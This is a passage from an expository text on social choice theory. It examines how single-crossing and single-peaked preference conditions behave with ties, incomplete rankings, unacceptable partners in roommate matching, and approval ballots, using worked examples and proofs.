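A possibly single-crossing profile is always seemingly single-crossing on the same row. If it were not, then for some pair of options a and b, one agent would strictly prefer a, a later one would strictly prefer b, and a still later one would strictly prefer a. Breaking ties doesn't change strict preferences, so the resulting linear orders could not be single-crossing on that row.

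The converse also holds for weak orders, though this is less obvious. If we fill in the ties separately for each pair of options so that the preference switches at most once, an agent with several ties might end up preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Recovering Single-Crossing Preferences From Approval Ballots*, show that we can always avoid such cycles, so the seemingly and possibly single-crossing conditions are equivalent. They credit the result to Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues, whose conference paper proves it for top orders, in which an agent strictly ranks some favourites and leaves all the other options tied last.

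The proof gives a rule for breaking ties. If agent i is indifferent between a and b, it copies the preference of the nearest agent to its left who strictly prefers one to the other. If no agent to the left does, it copies the nearest one to its right who does. If nobody has a strict preference between a and b, every agent breaks the tie using the same fixed list.

For any one pair, this rule cannot create an extra switch. Without the ties, the row is a, …, a, b, …, b, or the reverse. Each tie takes the value of the nearest strict view to its left, and any ties at the start take the first strict view to their right. For example, tie, a, tie, b, tie becomes a, a, a, b, b. In the temperature example, tie, 22, 24, tie becomes 22, 22, 24, 24. A fixed list could not have produced this row, because it would break both ties the same way, and here the first must become 22 and the last 24.

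The new rankings are transitive because the copying rule gives the same result as sorting a spreadsheet by several columns. In a row of five agents, agent 3 first sorts the options by its own ranking. It then breaks any remaining ties by agent 2's ranking, then agent 1's, then agent 4's, then agent 5's, and finally the fixed list.

Now suppose the new ranking puts a above b and b above c, and consider the first column in which the three are not all tied. In that column, a is at least as good as b and b is at least as good as c, because a strict preference in the other direction would have reversed one of the new comparisons. At least one of the two preferences is strict, since the three are not all tied. By transitivity, a ≻ c in that column. Since a and c are tied in every earlier column, the new ranking puts a above c.

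For weak orders, then, there are only two distinct conditions. In their survey, Elkind and colleagues list all three definitions without mentioning that the last two coincide. The equivalence also means that, for a given row, we can find out whether a suitable way of breaking the ties exists just by checking whether any pair has two strict switches.

When rankings are strict, narcissistic single-crossing preferences are single-peaked. Bredereck and colleagues show that this remains true for complete rankings with ties, if we read both conditions in the "possibly" sense. The proof for strict rankings carries over because every preference it uses is strict, even when other parts of the rankings contain ties.

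### Missing comparisons can force a cycle

Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues give an example in which seemingly single-crossing preferences are not possibly single-crossing. It uses partial orders, where a missing comparison is not a tie:

| Agent | Known preferences |
|---|---|
| 1 | a ≻ b ≻ c |
| 2 | c ≻ b |
| 3 | b ≻ a |
| 4 | a ≻ c |

The profile is seemingly single-crossing on the row 1, 2, 3, 4 because no pair switches twice. The preference between a and b switches once, from agent 1 to agent 3, and the preference between b and c switches once, from agent 1 to agent 2. The only two agents who compare a with c both prefer a.

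Single-crossing determines both of agent 4's missing comparisons. The preference between a and b has already switched to b by agent 3, so agent 4 must have b ≻ a. The preference between b and c has already switched to c by agent 2, so agent 4 must also have c ≻ b. Together these give c ≻ b ≻ a, which contradicts agent 4's known preference for a over c. Each pair can satisfy single-crossing on its own, but the three comparisons form a cycle.

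A different row avoids the problem. If agent 4 stands before agent 3, we can complete the preferences in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 as follows:

- Agent 1: a ≻ b ≻ c
- Agent 2: a ≻ c ≻ b
- Agent 4: a ≻ c ≻ b
- Agent 3: c ≻ b ≻ a

To rule this out, the 2015 paper adds three options, d, e and f, which every agent prefers to a, b and c. Agents 1 to 4 rank the new options d ≻ e ≻ f, e ≻ d ≻ f, e ≻ f ≻ d and f ≻ e ≻ d, respectively. Only agent 1 prefers d to e, and only agent 4 prefers f to e, so these two must be at the ends of the row. Agents 1 and 2 prefer d to f, while agents 3 and 4 prefer f to d, so agent 2 must be next to agent 1 and agent 3 next to agent 4. The row must therefore be 1, 2, 3, 4 or its reverse. The enlarged profile is seemingly single-crossing on that row but not possibly single-crossing on any row.

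Ties cannot produce this example. If agent 4 had a weak order with a ≻ c, option b could not be tied with both a and c, so agent 4 would have to prefer b to c or a to b. If it preferred b to c, then between b and c, agents 1, 2 and 4 would prefer b, c and b respectively. If it preferred a to b, then between a and b, agents 1, 3 and 4 would prefer a, b and a. Either way, the row would fail the seemingly single-crossing condition before we broke any ties.

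Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues mostly treat incomparable options as missing information about linear orders, which suits the possibly single-crossing condition. If agents are truly indifferent, they suggest that the seemingly single-crossing condition may be right, because no pair can be observed to cross more than once. They also suggest that the tie-sensitive condition may be more intuitive, because it allows a preference for a to become a preference for b only through indifference, and indifference cannot return afterwards. The possibly and seemingly single-crossing conditions coincide for weak orders, so someone who believes that the ties are real only has to decide whether indifference must come between preferring a and preferring b.

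### Why one agent's ties depend on the others

Once we have fixed the axis, we can test separately whether each agent's preferences are single-peaked, for example by the interval condition. So the way one agent breaks its ties does not restrict anyone else.

For single-crossing preferences, fixing the row does not separate the agents in this way. Any ranking is single-crossing by itself, because a row of one agent has no switches. A violation requires at least three agents, so whether a tie can be broken in a particular way depends on who else is in the row.

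In Bredereck and colleagues' profile, agent 1 has the ranking 1 ~ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4. It can break its tie either way and get a single-peaked ranking on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4. But for the profile to be single-crossing with the agents in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, agent 1 must choose option 1 over option 2, because agent 2 prefers option 1 and agents 3 and 4 prefer option 2. If agent 1 chose option 2, the agents' preferred options would be 2, 1, 2, 2, which switches twice. Without agent 2, either choice would work. Agent 2's presence therefore restricts how agent 1 can break its tie, even though agent 1's own ranking is the same in both cases.

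The equivalence between seemingly and possibly single-crossing limits this dependence. With weak orders, how we break one agent's tie between two options depends on how we break other agents' ties between the same two, but we can always settle all the pairs together. With partial orders, the pairs can also conflict, as agent 4's cycle shows. But to check single-peakedness on a given axis, we can look for v-valleys and u-valleys one agent at a time, even with partial orders.

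### The economists' definitions

Economists had versions of single-crossing for weak preferences well before 2015, and these match the tie-sensitive condition. Paul Rothstein introduced one of them, order restriction, in 1990. *Order-restricted preferences and strategy-proof social choice rules* (Saporiti and Tohmé, 2001) describes it this way: for any pair of options x and y, we can divide the row of agents into three consecutive intervals, containing those who prefer x, those who are indifferent, and those who prefer y. The paper explains that ordering people is often more natural than ordering options. For example, the possible distributions of wealth in a society have no obvious order, but we can order its members by wealth.

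The other version comes from Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, who show that several earlier conditions in the literature on voting either imply a general single-crossing condition or are equivalent to it. In Barberà and Moreno's statement of the condition for weak preferences, it uses an order of the options as well as a row of agents. Suppose y comes after x in the order of options. The condition then has two parts:

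- If an agent finds y at least as good as x, so does every agent further along the row.
- If an agent strictly prefers y to x, so does every agent further along the row.

The first part puts everyone who strictly prefers x at the beginning of the row, but on its own it would still allow the order x, y, tie. The second part rules this out by putting everyone who strictly prefers y at the end. Any indifferent agents must then be in between, so the profile is tie-sensitive.

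Conversely, if a profile is tie-sensitive, we can construct the order of options from the preferences of the first and last agents in the row. We list the options from best to worst according to the first agent. If the first agent is indifferent between two options, the one that the last agent likes less comes first. If both agents are indifferent, the tie-sensitive condition implies that everyone is, and either order will do. For any x listed before y, the row then begins with any agents who prefer x, continues with any who are indifferent, and ends with any who prefer y. Both parts of the Gans–Smart condition follow.

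Barberà and Moreno credit Gans and Smart with proving that their condition is equivalent to order restriction. For complete weak orders, Barberà and Moreno's version is the same as the tie-sensitive condition, though Bredereck and colleagues say only that it resembles it.

Barberà and Moreno use a small profile with ties to show that this kind of single-crossing does not imply single-peakedness:

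- Agent 1: x ≻ y ≻ z
- Agent 2: x ~ y ≻ z
- Agent 3: z ≻ x ~ y

With the agents in numerical order, their preferences are x, tie, tie on {x, y}; x, x, z on {x, z}; and y, y, z on {y, z}. The profile is therefore tie-sensitive. It is not single-plateaued, because agent 3's tie would require z to lie between x and y, which would give agent 1 a valley at z. But it is possibly single-peaked on the axis x ◁ y ◁ z, so the example separates single-crossing only from the narrower definitions of single-peakedness. To separate single-crossing from possibly single-peaked preferences, we need a profile that is single-crossing only, such as the strict one in the first section.

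The term "single-crossing" can therefore mean different things when preferences have ties. Barberà and Moreno use it for the tie-sensitive condition, whereas Bredereck and colleagues and Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues use it for possibly single-crossing, which is wider. A theorem that assumes the tie-sensitive condition may fail under the wider one, as some results about majority voting do.

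## What changes when an agent finds some partners unacceptable?

An agent's list of acceptable partners does not show how it regards the options it refuses. Suppose the axis is 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 and an agent would accept 1 or 3, preferring 1, but refuses 2. Its list is 1 ≻ 3, which has two common readings:

- Tied last: the agent likes every option it refuses less than every option it accepts, and is indifferent among those it refuses. The list stands for 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2.
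- Unranked: the agent makes no comparison that involves an option it refuses. The list stands for 1 ≻ 3 and nothing else.

If 2 is tied last, it lies between two better options, so the agent has a valley and is not single-peaked on this axis. If 2 is unranked, there is no valley, because the agent has not compared 2 with anything. The order 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 is single-peaked and agrees with the agent's only known preference, 1 ≻ 3.

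With three options and no ties, an agent can have 15 different nonempty lists. On the axis 1, 2, 3, eleven of them are single-peaked whether missing options are treated as unranked or as tied last. Two more, 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 and 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, fail under both readings. The other two, 1 ≻ 3 and 3 ≻ 1, leave out the middle option and are single-peaked only if missing options are unranked. The difference between the readings grows quickly with the number of options. With ten options, there are almost 9.9 million possible lists, of which 29,524 are single-peaked on a given axis if missing options are unranked, but only 2,036 if they are tied last.

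### Refusals that follow the axis

If unacceptable options are treated as tied for last, the acceptable ones must form an interval of the axis. This follows from the interval condition, because the acceptable options are exactly those at least as good as the worst acceptable one. Conversely, if the acceptable options form an interval and the agent's ranking has no valley within it, adding the unacceptable options in a tie at the bottom creates no valley. They all lie outside the interval, so none of them has better options on both sides.

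The idea comes from work on public goods. Cantala (2004), in *Choosing the level of a public good when agents have an outside option*, studies groups that choose the level or location of a good that nobody has to use. Each agent has single-peaked preferences and opts out if the good would give it less than its reservation utility. For example, someone may want a swimming pool as close to home as possible, but not go at all if it is more than an hour away.

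Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra define a version of single-peakedness for weak orders, which they call single-peaked with outside options. For each agent, it must be possible to cut the axis into five consecutive segments. The middle segment contains only the agent's single best option. Preference rises strictly along the segment to its left and falls strictly along the segment to its right. The options in the two outermost segments are all tied and strictly worse than those in the other three. Any segment except the middle one may be empty.

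Within the acceptable set, this is Black's definition. On the axis a ◁ b ◁ c ◁ d ◁ e, with a and e tied last, it allows c ≻ b ~ d but not b ~ c ≻ d, because the second ranking has two best options. Both rankings are possibly single-peaked. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra note that the two conditions coincide for top orders, in which the acceptable options have no ties.

Menon and Larson (2015) use the same condition in *Reinstating Combinatorial Protections for Manipulation and Bribery* for voters who rank only some of the candidates. On the axis 2 ◁ 4 ◁ 3 ◁ 1, they count the ballots 4 ≻ 3 and 4 ≻ 2 as single-peaked, but not 4 ≻ 1, because it skips candidate 3. If the missing candidates could fall anywhere in the voter's order, 4 ≻ 1 would also be single-peaked, since the full order could be 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2.

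Matching theorists often describe refusals in a third way, by including an outside option in the ranking. Mandal (2023), in *Compatibility between stability and strategy-proofness with single-peaked preferences on trees*, explains that in matching this option is to remain unmatched. *Simple dominance of fixed priority top trading cycles* (2022), on assigning objects to agents, calls an object acceptable to an agent if the agent prefers it to the outside option. The agent still ranks the objects it refuses, but below the outside option.

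It is reasonable to require that the acceptable options form an interval if an agent has a single-peaked ranking of all the options and refuses everything below some point in it, because the top part of a single-peaked ranking is always an interval. The tied-last reading keeps this interval but discards the agent's ranking of the options below the cut-off. If only one option is below the cut-off, we also can't tell where the cut-off was. For example, 1 ≻ 2 with 3 refused becomes 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, the same as for an agent who accepts 3. We can therefore use the tied-last ranking to test for structure, but a matching problem still needs a separate record of who accepts whom.

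### Refusals that ignore the axis

An agent may also refuse a partner for reasons unrelated to the axis. Someone who ranks roommates by preferred temperature may refuse a heavy smoker whose ideal temperature matches their own. A kidney patient who ranks donors by age may be unable to use one donor's kidney because of blood type. Bredereck and colleagues mention both agents who do not want to be matched with each other and agents who are not allowed to be. Their definition leaves such partners unranked, so the acceptable set can have gaps along the axis.

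Fitzsimmons and Lackner use the same kind of list in voting and call it a local weak order. It is a weak order on some of the options. The others are isolated, meaning that the voter does not compare them with any option. It suits voters who do not know all the candidates.

To test a local weak order on a given axis, we can remove the isolated options from the axis and look for a valley among the rest. We don't need to look for u-valleys, because the ranked options form a weak order. So it makes no difference to single-peakedness whether we ignore the missing comparisons or try to fill them in. But finding a suitable axis is much harder for local weak orders than for top orders.

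The definition of single-peakedness needs careful wording when agents can refuse partners. Bredereck and colleagues call an agent single-peaked on an axis if, for any three options x, y and z in that order along it, x ≻ y implies y ≽ z. For complete weak orders, this is equivalent to ruling out valleys. If x ≻ y but y ≽ z is false, then z ≻ y, so y is worse than both x and z. But if the agent refuses z, then y ≽ z is false only because the agent does not compare y with z.

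Read literally, the condition then gives odd results. On the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3, it would reject the list 1 ≻ 2 with 3 missing, which is harmless under either reading. It would accept the mirror image, 3 ≻ 2 with 1 missing, because the first part of the condition, 1 ≻ 2, is false. A preference could therefore be single-peaked on an axis but not on the same axis reversed. The condition would also reject lists that Bredereck and colleagues themselves treat as single-peaked, such as 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 2 on the axis 3 ◁ 2 ◁ 1 ◁ 4 ◁ 5 ◁ 6, because the agent prefers 1 to 5 and refuses 6.

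The condition works as intended if we apply it only when the agent accepts all three options. The no-valley condition doesn't need this restriction, because a valley consists of two strict preferences, x ≻ y and z ≻ y, and an agent can have both only if it ranks all three options.

### When only one side accepts

Bredereck and colleagues first remove one-sided acceptances. This leaves the stable matchings unchanged, because two agents cannot form a blocking pair if either finds the other unacceptable.

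Under the tied-last reading, however, this tidying can destroy the structure. Suppose four agents rank one another by distance in ideal temperature, but differ in how large a difference they will accept:

| Agent | Ideal | Accepts a difference of up to | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15° | 4° | 1 ≻ 2 |
| 2 | 19° | 7° | 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4 |
| 3 | 22° | 3° | 3 ≻ 2 |
| 4 | 26° | 7° | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 |

Every acceptable set is an interval, and with unacceptable options tied last, all four agents are single-peaked on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4. The only one-sided acceptance is between agents 3 and 4, who are four degrees apart; 4 accepts 3, but 3 refuses 4. Removing 3 from agent 4's list leaves 4 ≻ 2, which has a gap at 3.

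The profile is no longer single-peaked on any axis. Agents 1, 3 and 4 now each accept only themselves and agent 2, so each must be next to agent 2 on the axis, but agent 2 can have only two neighbours. The change that made the profile lose single-peakedness has no effect on the matching problem.

The problem does not arise if everyone accepts partners up to the same maximum distance, because distance is symmetric and so acceptance is mutual. Otherwise, we should test for structure before removing one-sided acceptances.

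If the refused options are unranked, removing a name from an agent's list only deletes comparisons, so it cannot create a valley, but it can hide one. For example, an agent with the ranking 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 2 has a valley at 2 on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3. If 2 refuses this agent and we delete 2 from the list, the valley disappears.

Mutual acceptance also makes the interval requirement more demanding. Suppose every agent accepts itself, all acceptance is mutual, and agents i and k accept each other. Since their acceptable sets are intervals, both accept everyone between them on the axis. Now take two agents j and j′ in between, in the order i, j, j′, k. Agent i accepts j′, so j′ accepts i and therefore also j, who is between them. So everyone from i to k must accept everyone else in that range. It follows that if two neighbours on the axis don't accept each other, nobody on one side of the gap between them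 can be matched with anybody on the other.

### Whether an agent is on its own list

Including an agent in its own list does not affect which matchings are stable. Bredereck and colleagues include it because an agent who likes similar partners would, in principle, like an identical one best. In *Rank-Envy-Freeness in Roommate Matchings* (2023), Coutance, Maddila and Wilczynski have each agent rank only the others.

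The choice affects both conditions. Take the four-agent profile from the first section that has no stable matching. Leaving each agent out of its own list gives:

- Agent 1: 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 4
- Agent 2: 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 4
- Agent 3: 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 4
- Agent 4: 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1

These lists have no valleys on the axis 1 ◁ 2 ◁ 3 ◁ 4 if we remove each agent from the axis when testing its own list. They are also single-crossing with the agents in any order, because only two agents compare any given pair, and the preference can switch at most once between two agents. For example, only agents 3 and 4 still compare 1 with 2. The same is true of every profile of four agents who do not rank themselves. Once we put each agent back at the top of its own list, the profile is neither single-peaked nor single-crossing.

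Coutance and colleagues avoid this by also requiring each agent's favourite partner to be next to that agent on the axis. They call a single-peaked profile that meets this requirement narcissistically single-peaked. The profile above fails on this axis because agent 3's favourite is agent 1, two places away. For complete rankings without ties, the condition is equivalent to requiring the profile to be single-peaked after each agent is added at the top of its own ranking. If agent i's favourite is its right-hand neighbour, i's preference must fall to the right of that neighbour and to the left of i's left-hand neighbour, so the ranking stays single-peaked when i is added at the top.

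Coutance and colleagues assume that every agent ranks every other agent. When agents can refuse partners, the two approaches can give different results. An agent who refuses both its neighbours and accepts only one agent further away cannot have a favourite partner next to it. But if the agent is included in its own list and the partners it refuses are left unranked, the list has only two names, too few to form a valley.

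Under the tied-last reading, we must also not treat an agent's absence from its own list as a refusal. Otherwise, if agent 3 accepts only agents 2 and 4, its list would have a gap at its own position.

### Single-crossing with fewer comparisons, or with more

For single-crossing, refusals remove constraints if the refused options are unranked, but add constraints if they are tied last. In the first case, an agent drops out of the row for every pair that includes an option they refuse. In the second, the agent strictly prefers every option they accept to every option they refuse.

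This profile, from Bredereck and colleagues, shows how large the difference can be:

| Agent | List |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 2 |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 3 |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 4 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 5 |
| 5 | 5 ≻ 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 |
| 6 | 6 ≻ 5 |

Agents 1 to 5 form a ring in which each accepts the agents on either side of it, and agent 5 also accepts agent 6. No pair of options appears on more than two lists. A preference between two options can switch twice only if at least three agents compare them, so the profile is single-crossing in all 720 orders of the agents. The single-crossing condition therefore doesn't restrict how these agents' preferences are related. The profile has no ties, so it also satisfies the tie-sensitive condition, but it has no stable matching.

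If we put the refused options last instead, the number of strict comparisons rises from 19 to 71, and no order of the agents works. Consider how agents 1 to 5 now compare three pairs of options:

- On {1, 3}, agents 3 and 4 prefer 3, and the others prefer 1.
- On {2, 4}, agents 4 and 5 prefer 4, and the others prefer 2.
- On {3, 5}, agents 5 and 1 prefer 5, and the others prefer 3.

In each case, the two agents in the minority must be next to each other at one end of the row of five. There are three different pairs but only two ends, so no row satisfies every case.

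The tied-last reading often conflicts with the tie-sensitive condition, however. An agent who refuses both x and y is indifferent between them, so it would have to stand between those who prefer x and those who prefer y. In the temperature example, an agent usually refuses both because both are too far away, which puts it at an end of the row. Such a profile still meets the weaker condition of being possibly single-crossing. An agent who prefers one of two roommates has an ideal temperature closer to that roommate's, so those who prefer the cooler one and those who prefer the warmer one occupy separate parts of the row, however much difference each agent will accept.

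The unranked reading itself has two versions for single-crossing. Bredereck and colleagues break ties among the options an agent accepts, but never add the options it refuses. Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues regard a missing comparison as unknown, and ask whether we can complete every agent's preferences to a linear order on all the options so that the result is single-crossing. For single-peakedness on a given axis, ignoring and completing amount to the same thing. For single-crossing they do not, as we can see by adapting the example in the last section of missing comparisons that force a cycle:

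| Agent | List | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d ≻ e ≻ f ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c | none |
| 2 | e ≻ d ≻ f ≻ c ≻ b | a |
| 3 | e ≻ f ≻ d ≻ b ≻ a | c |
| 4 | f ≻ e ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c | b |

As before, the rankings of d, e and f allow only the row 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse. On that row, no pair switches twice among the agents who accept both options, so the profile is single-crossing in Bredereck and colleagues' sense. But b fits nowhere in agent 4's ranking, again because the row would require c ≻ b ≻ a, while agent 4 prefers a to c.

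The right version of the definition depends on why an option is missing from an agent's ranking. If agent 4 has never heard of b, it presumably has some opinion of b to discover, and it is reasonable to ask whether that opinion could fit the pattern. But if b is a donor with the wrong blood type, the ranking has no missing opinion to fill in.

### From single-crossing to single-peaked

When every agent accepts every other, narcissistic single-crossing preferences are single-peaked on the row of agents, even with ties. The proof, given for strict rankings in the first section, shows what can fail when agents refuse partners. It assumes, for contradiction, that some agent i has a valley at k, with j before k and l after k in the row, where i may be j or l. Step 1 uses the pair {j, k} to show that i comes before k, and step 2 uses the pair {k, l} to show that i comes after k.

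The proof uses completeness to ensure that agents j and k both compare j with k, and that k and l both compare k with l. If j and k refuse each other and refused options are unranked, neither agent compares j with k, so nothing forces i to stand before k and step 1 fails. Step 2 fails in the same way if k and l refuse each other. If j and k accept each other, and k and l do too, the proof holds regardless of refusals elsewhere. So on a single-crossing row of narcissistic agents, a valley can occur only if its middle option and one of its outer options refuse each other.

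### Six agents for whom the implication fails

Bredereck and colleagues show with this profile that such valleys can occur, even without ties:

| Agent | List | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ≻ 3 ≻ 4 ≻ 2 ≻ 5 ≻ 6 | none |
| 2 | 2 ≻ 4 ≻ 3 ≻ 6 ≻ 5 ≻ 1 | none |
| 3 | 3 ≻ 2 ≻ 1 ≻ 6 ≻ 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 ≻ 1 ≻ 2 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | 5 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 4, 6 |
| 6 | 6 ≻ 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1 | 4, 5 |

The profile is narcissistic, acceptance is mutual, and the agents are single-crossing in the order 5, 6, 2, 3, 4, 1. Everyone ranks both 1 and 2. Agents 5, 6, 2 and 3 prefer 2, while agents 4 and 1 prefer 1. On the pair {1, 5}, agents 5 and 2 prefer 5, agents 3 and 1 prefer 1, and agents 6 and 4 make no comparison. For each of the other thirteen pairs, the preference also switches at most once along the order.

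The same order does not work as an axis, because agent 4 stands between agents 3 and 1, but agent 1 ranks both 3 and itself above 4. In the notation of the proof, i is agent 1, j is 3, k is 4 and l is 1. Step 2 still holds because agents 4 and 1 accept each other, so agent 1 must stand after agent 4, and it does. Step 1 would require agent 1 to stand before agent 4, but it does not apply here because it relies on agents 3 and 4 comparing themselves with each other, and they find each other unacceptable. Only agents 2 and 1 compare 3 with 4. Agent 2 prefers 4 and agent 1 prefers 3, so the preference switches only once.

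If agents 3 and 4 accepted each other, each would prefer itself to the other. Along the row, agents 2, 3, 4 and 1 would then prefer 4, 3, 4 and 3 respectively. The preference would switch three times, and single-crossing allows at most one switch, so the row would no longer be single-crossing.

No other axis works either. Agents 1, 2 and 3 all accept 1, 5 and 6, and they rank them as follows:

- Agent 1: 1 ≻ 5 ≻ 6
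- Agent 2: 6 ≻ 5 ≻ 1
- Agent 3: 1 ≻ 6 ≻ 5

Each of the three options comes last for someone, so whichever is in the middle is a valley for some agent. This conflict depends on agents 5 and 6 refusing each other. If they accepted each other, agents 5 and 1 would prefer 5 to 6, while agents 6, 2 and 3 would prefer 6 to 5, so the preference would switch twice along the order 5, 6, 2, 3, 1.

One refusal is enough to make the implication fail. If we delete agent 4 from the profile, the only refusal left is between agents 5 and 6. The five remaining agents are still narcissistic and single-crossing in the order 5, 6, 2, 3, 1, and the conflict over options 1, 5 and 6 remains.

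The implication holds again under the tied-last reading, because every list becomes a complete weak order. If each agent is on its own list, it strictly prefers itself to everyone it refuses, and the proof uses no other comparisons from j, k and l. If agents 3 and 4 refuse each other, agent 3 prefers 3 to 4 and agent 4 prefers 4 to 3, just as if they had accepted each other. So the six-agent profile is not single-crossing in any order under this reading. More generally, any narcissistic profile that is single-crossing with refused options tied last is also single-peaked on the same row, and every acceptable set is an interval of that row.

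## What is left when agents only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable?

In approval voting, each voter marks the candidates they find good enough and leaves the rest unmarked. Such a ballot represents a weak order with at most two levels. The voter strictly prefers every marked candidate to every unmarked one, and is indifferent between candidates on the same level. Approving everyone and approving no one therefore both express complete indifference.

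In *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, Elkind and Lackner (2015) work out what single-peaked and single-crossing mean when agents only sort options into acceptable and unacceptable. Several conditions that differ for rankings with more than two levels coincide in this case.

### Intervals of options and intervals of agents

A weak order is possibly single-peaked on an axis if, for every option, the options at least as good as it form an interval of the axis. With only two levels, these options are either the approved set or the set of all options. The set of all options is always an interval, so a profile is possibly single-peaked exactly when every agent's approved set is an interval of some common axis. Elkind and Lackner call this condition candidate interval.

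The narrower definitions allow very few of these preferences. A single-plateaued agent cannot tie two options on the same side of its plateau, so it must accept everything except perhaps the two ends of the axis. With ten options, there are 1,023 two-level preferences, of which 55 are possibly single-peaked on a given axis and only 4 are single-plateaued. With five or more options, no two-level preference satisfies Black's or Arrow's definition.

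Elkind and Lackner show that candidate interval holds exactly when we can place the agents and options on a line so that each agent approves the options within some distance of itself, where the distance may vary between agents. Given an axis on which each agent approves an interval of options, we can space the options evenly and put each agent at the centre of its interval. So any possibly single-peaked ballots could have come from agents with different ideal temperatures and different tolerances.

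Voter interval uses a row of agents instead. It requires that, for every option, the agents who approve it form an unbroken stretch of the row. One small table separates the two conditions:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | yes |

When the rows are agents and the columns are options, agents 1 to 4 approve {a, b, c}, {a}, {b} and {c}, respectively. These sets are all intervals of a ◁ b ◁ c, so the profile satisfies candidate interval. It does not satisfy voter interval, because only agents 1 and 2 approve a, only 1 and 3 approve b, and only 1 and 4 approve c. Agent 1 would therefore have to be next to three other agents in the ordering of agents, but can be next to at most two.

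Now let the columns be agents and the rows be options. Agent a approves {1, 2}, agent b approves {1, 3} and agent c approves {1, 4}. All three approve option 1, and each other option has one approver, so voter interval holds. Candidate interval fails because option 1 would have to be next to options 2, 3 and 4 on the axis, where it can have at most two neighbours.

Exchanging rows and columns turns one condition into the other. In a roommates problem where all acceptance is mutual, this exchange leaves the table unchanged, so the two conditions are equivalent.

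### The three single-crossing conditions

With two levels, an agent has a strict preference between a and b only if it approves exactly one of them. The seemingly single-crossing condition therefore requires an ordering of the agents in which, for every pair a and b, all agents who approve a but not b come before, or all come after, those who approve b but not a. This condition is equivalent to the possibly single-crossing condition, as it is for all weak orders.

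Every voter-interval profile satisfies this condition under the same ordering of agents. If an agent who approves b but not a stood between two who approve a but not b, the approvers of a would not form an interval.

Candidate interval preferences are also possibly single-crossing. To show this, we can order the agents by the midpoints of their approved intervals. If a is to the left of b, an interval that contains a but not b starts and ends further left than one that contains b but not a, so everyone who prefers a comes before everyone who prefers b. Possibly single-peaked preferences are therefore always possibly single-crossing, whereas single-peaked strict rankings may not be single-crossing.

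The converse fails. Elkind and Lackner give the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}, which could come from the single-crossing rankings a ≻ b ≻ c, c ≻ a ≻ b and c ≻ b ≻ a. These ballots satisfy neither candidate interval nor voter interval. Candidate interval would require every two options to be neighbours on the axis, and voter interval would require every two agents to be neighbours in the row, but three items in a line cannot all be neighbours.

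The tie-sensitive condition is much stricter. Elkind and Lackner prove that it allows at most three different preferences, however many agents and options there are. Suppose the first agent in the row approves the set u and the last approves w. If both are indifferent between two options, everyone else is too, because indifferent agents must stand between those who prefer one option and those who prefer the other. So the options form four blocks (in both sets, only in u, only in w, and in neither), and each agent approves all or none of each block.

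When no block is empty, the first and last agents both prefer the options in both sets to those in neither, so everyone does. Apart from u and w, this leaves only two possible approved sets, their overlap and their union. These cannot both occur. The first agent is indifferent between an option in both sets and one only in u, and the last agent is not. Everyone approves the option in both sets, so the agents who also approve the one only in u must come before those who do not. An agent who approves the union must therefore come before one who approves the overlap, but the options only in w require the opposite order. The cases with empty blocks are similar.

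Any tie-sensitive single-crossing profile satisfies candidate interval, which means the options can be ordered so that each agent approves a consecutive run of them. If u and w are the first and last agents in the single-crossing order, we can put the options approved only by u first, then those approved by both, then those approved only by w, and finally those approved by neither. The profile also satisfies voter interval, which means the agents can be ordered so that each option is approved by a consecutive run of agents. The single-crossing order has this property once we move any agents who approve nothing to the end. For example, three agents who approve {a, b}, {b} and {b, c}, in that order, form a tie-sensitive profile with both properties.

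Some authors use "single-crossing" to mean voter interval. *On the Parallelizability of Approval-Based Committee Rules* (2025) in effect does this by equating the recognition of single-crossing approval ballots with the consecutive-ones problem, which is to decide whether the columns of a table of zeros and ones can be reordered so that the ones in each row are adjacent. The ballots {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} are single-crossing in the "possibly" sense but do not satisfy voter interval.

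### Forbidden patterns

*Restricted Domains of Dichotomous Preferences with Possibly Incomplete Information* (Terzopoulou, Karpov and Obraztsova, 2021) describes several of these structures by their forbidden patterns. A forbidden pattern is a small table that we cannot get from a profile with that structure by deleting and reordering agents and options.

The list of patterns for voter interval is infinite. Alan Tucker found it in 1972. The table above, with rows as agents, is one of the patterns. Swapping rows and columns gives the list for candidate interval.

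A stricter condition, voter extremal interval, requires the approvers of each option to stand together at one end of the row. Terzopoulou and colleagues prove that it has exactly five forbidden patterns. Four involve three agents, each of whom disagrees with the other two about some option, so all three would have to be at an end. In the fifth, four agents hold the four possible combinations of views on two options, and no row works for the same reason as in the first section's profile that is only single-peaked.

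If a structure has finitely many forbidden patterns, we can test for it in polynomial time by examining every small part of the table. For 40 agents and 10 options, the five patterns require about 5.3 million checks. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives a simple test that takes time proportional to the size of the table. Candidate interval and voter interval have infinitely many forbidden patterns, but both are easy to test for with the consecutive-ones method.

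### Ballots with blanks

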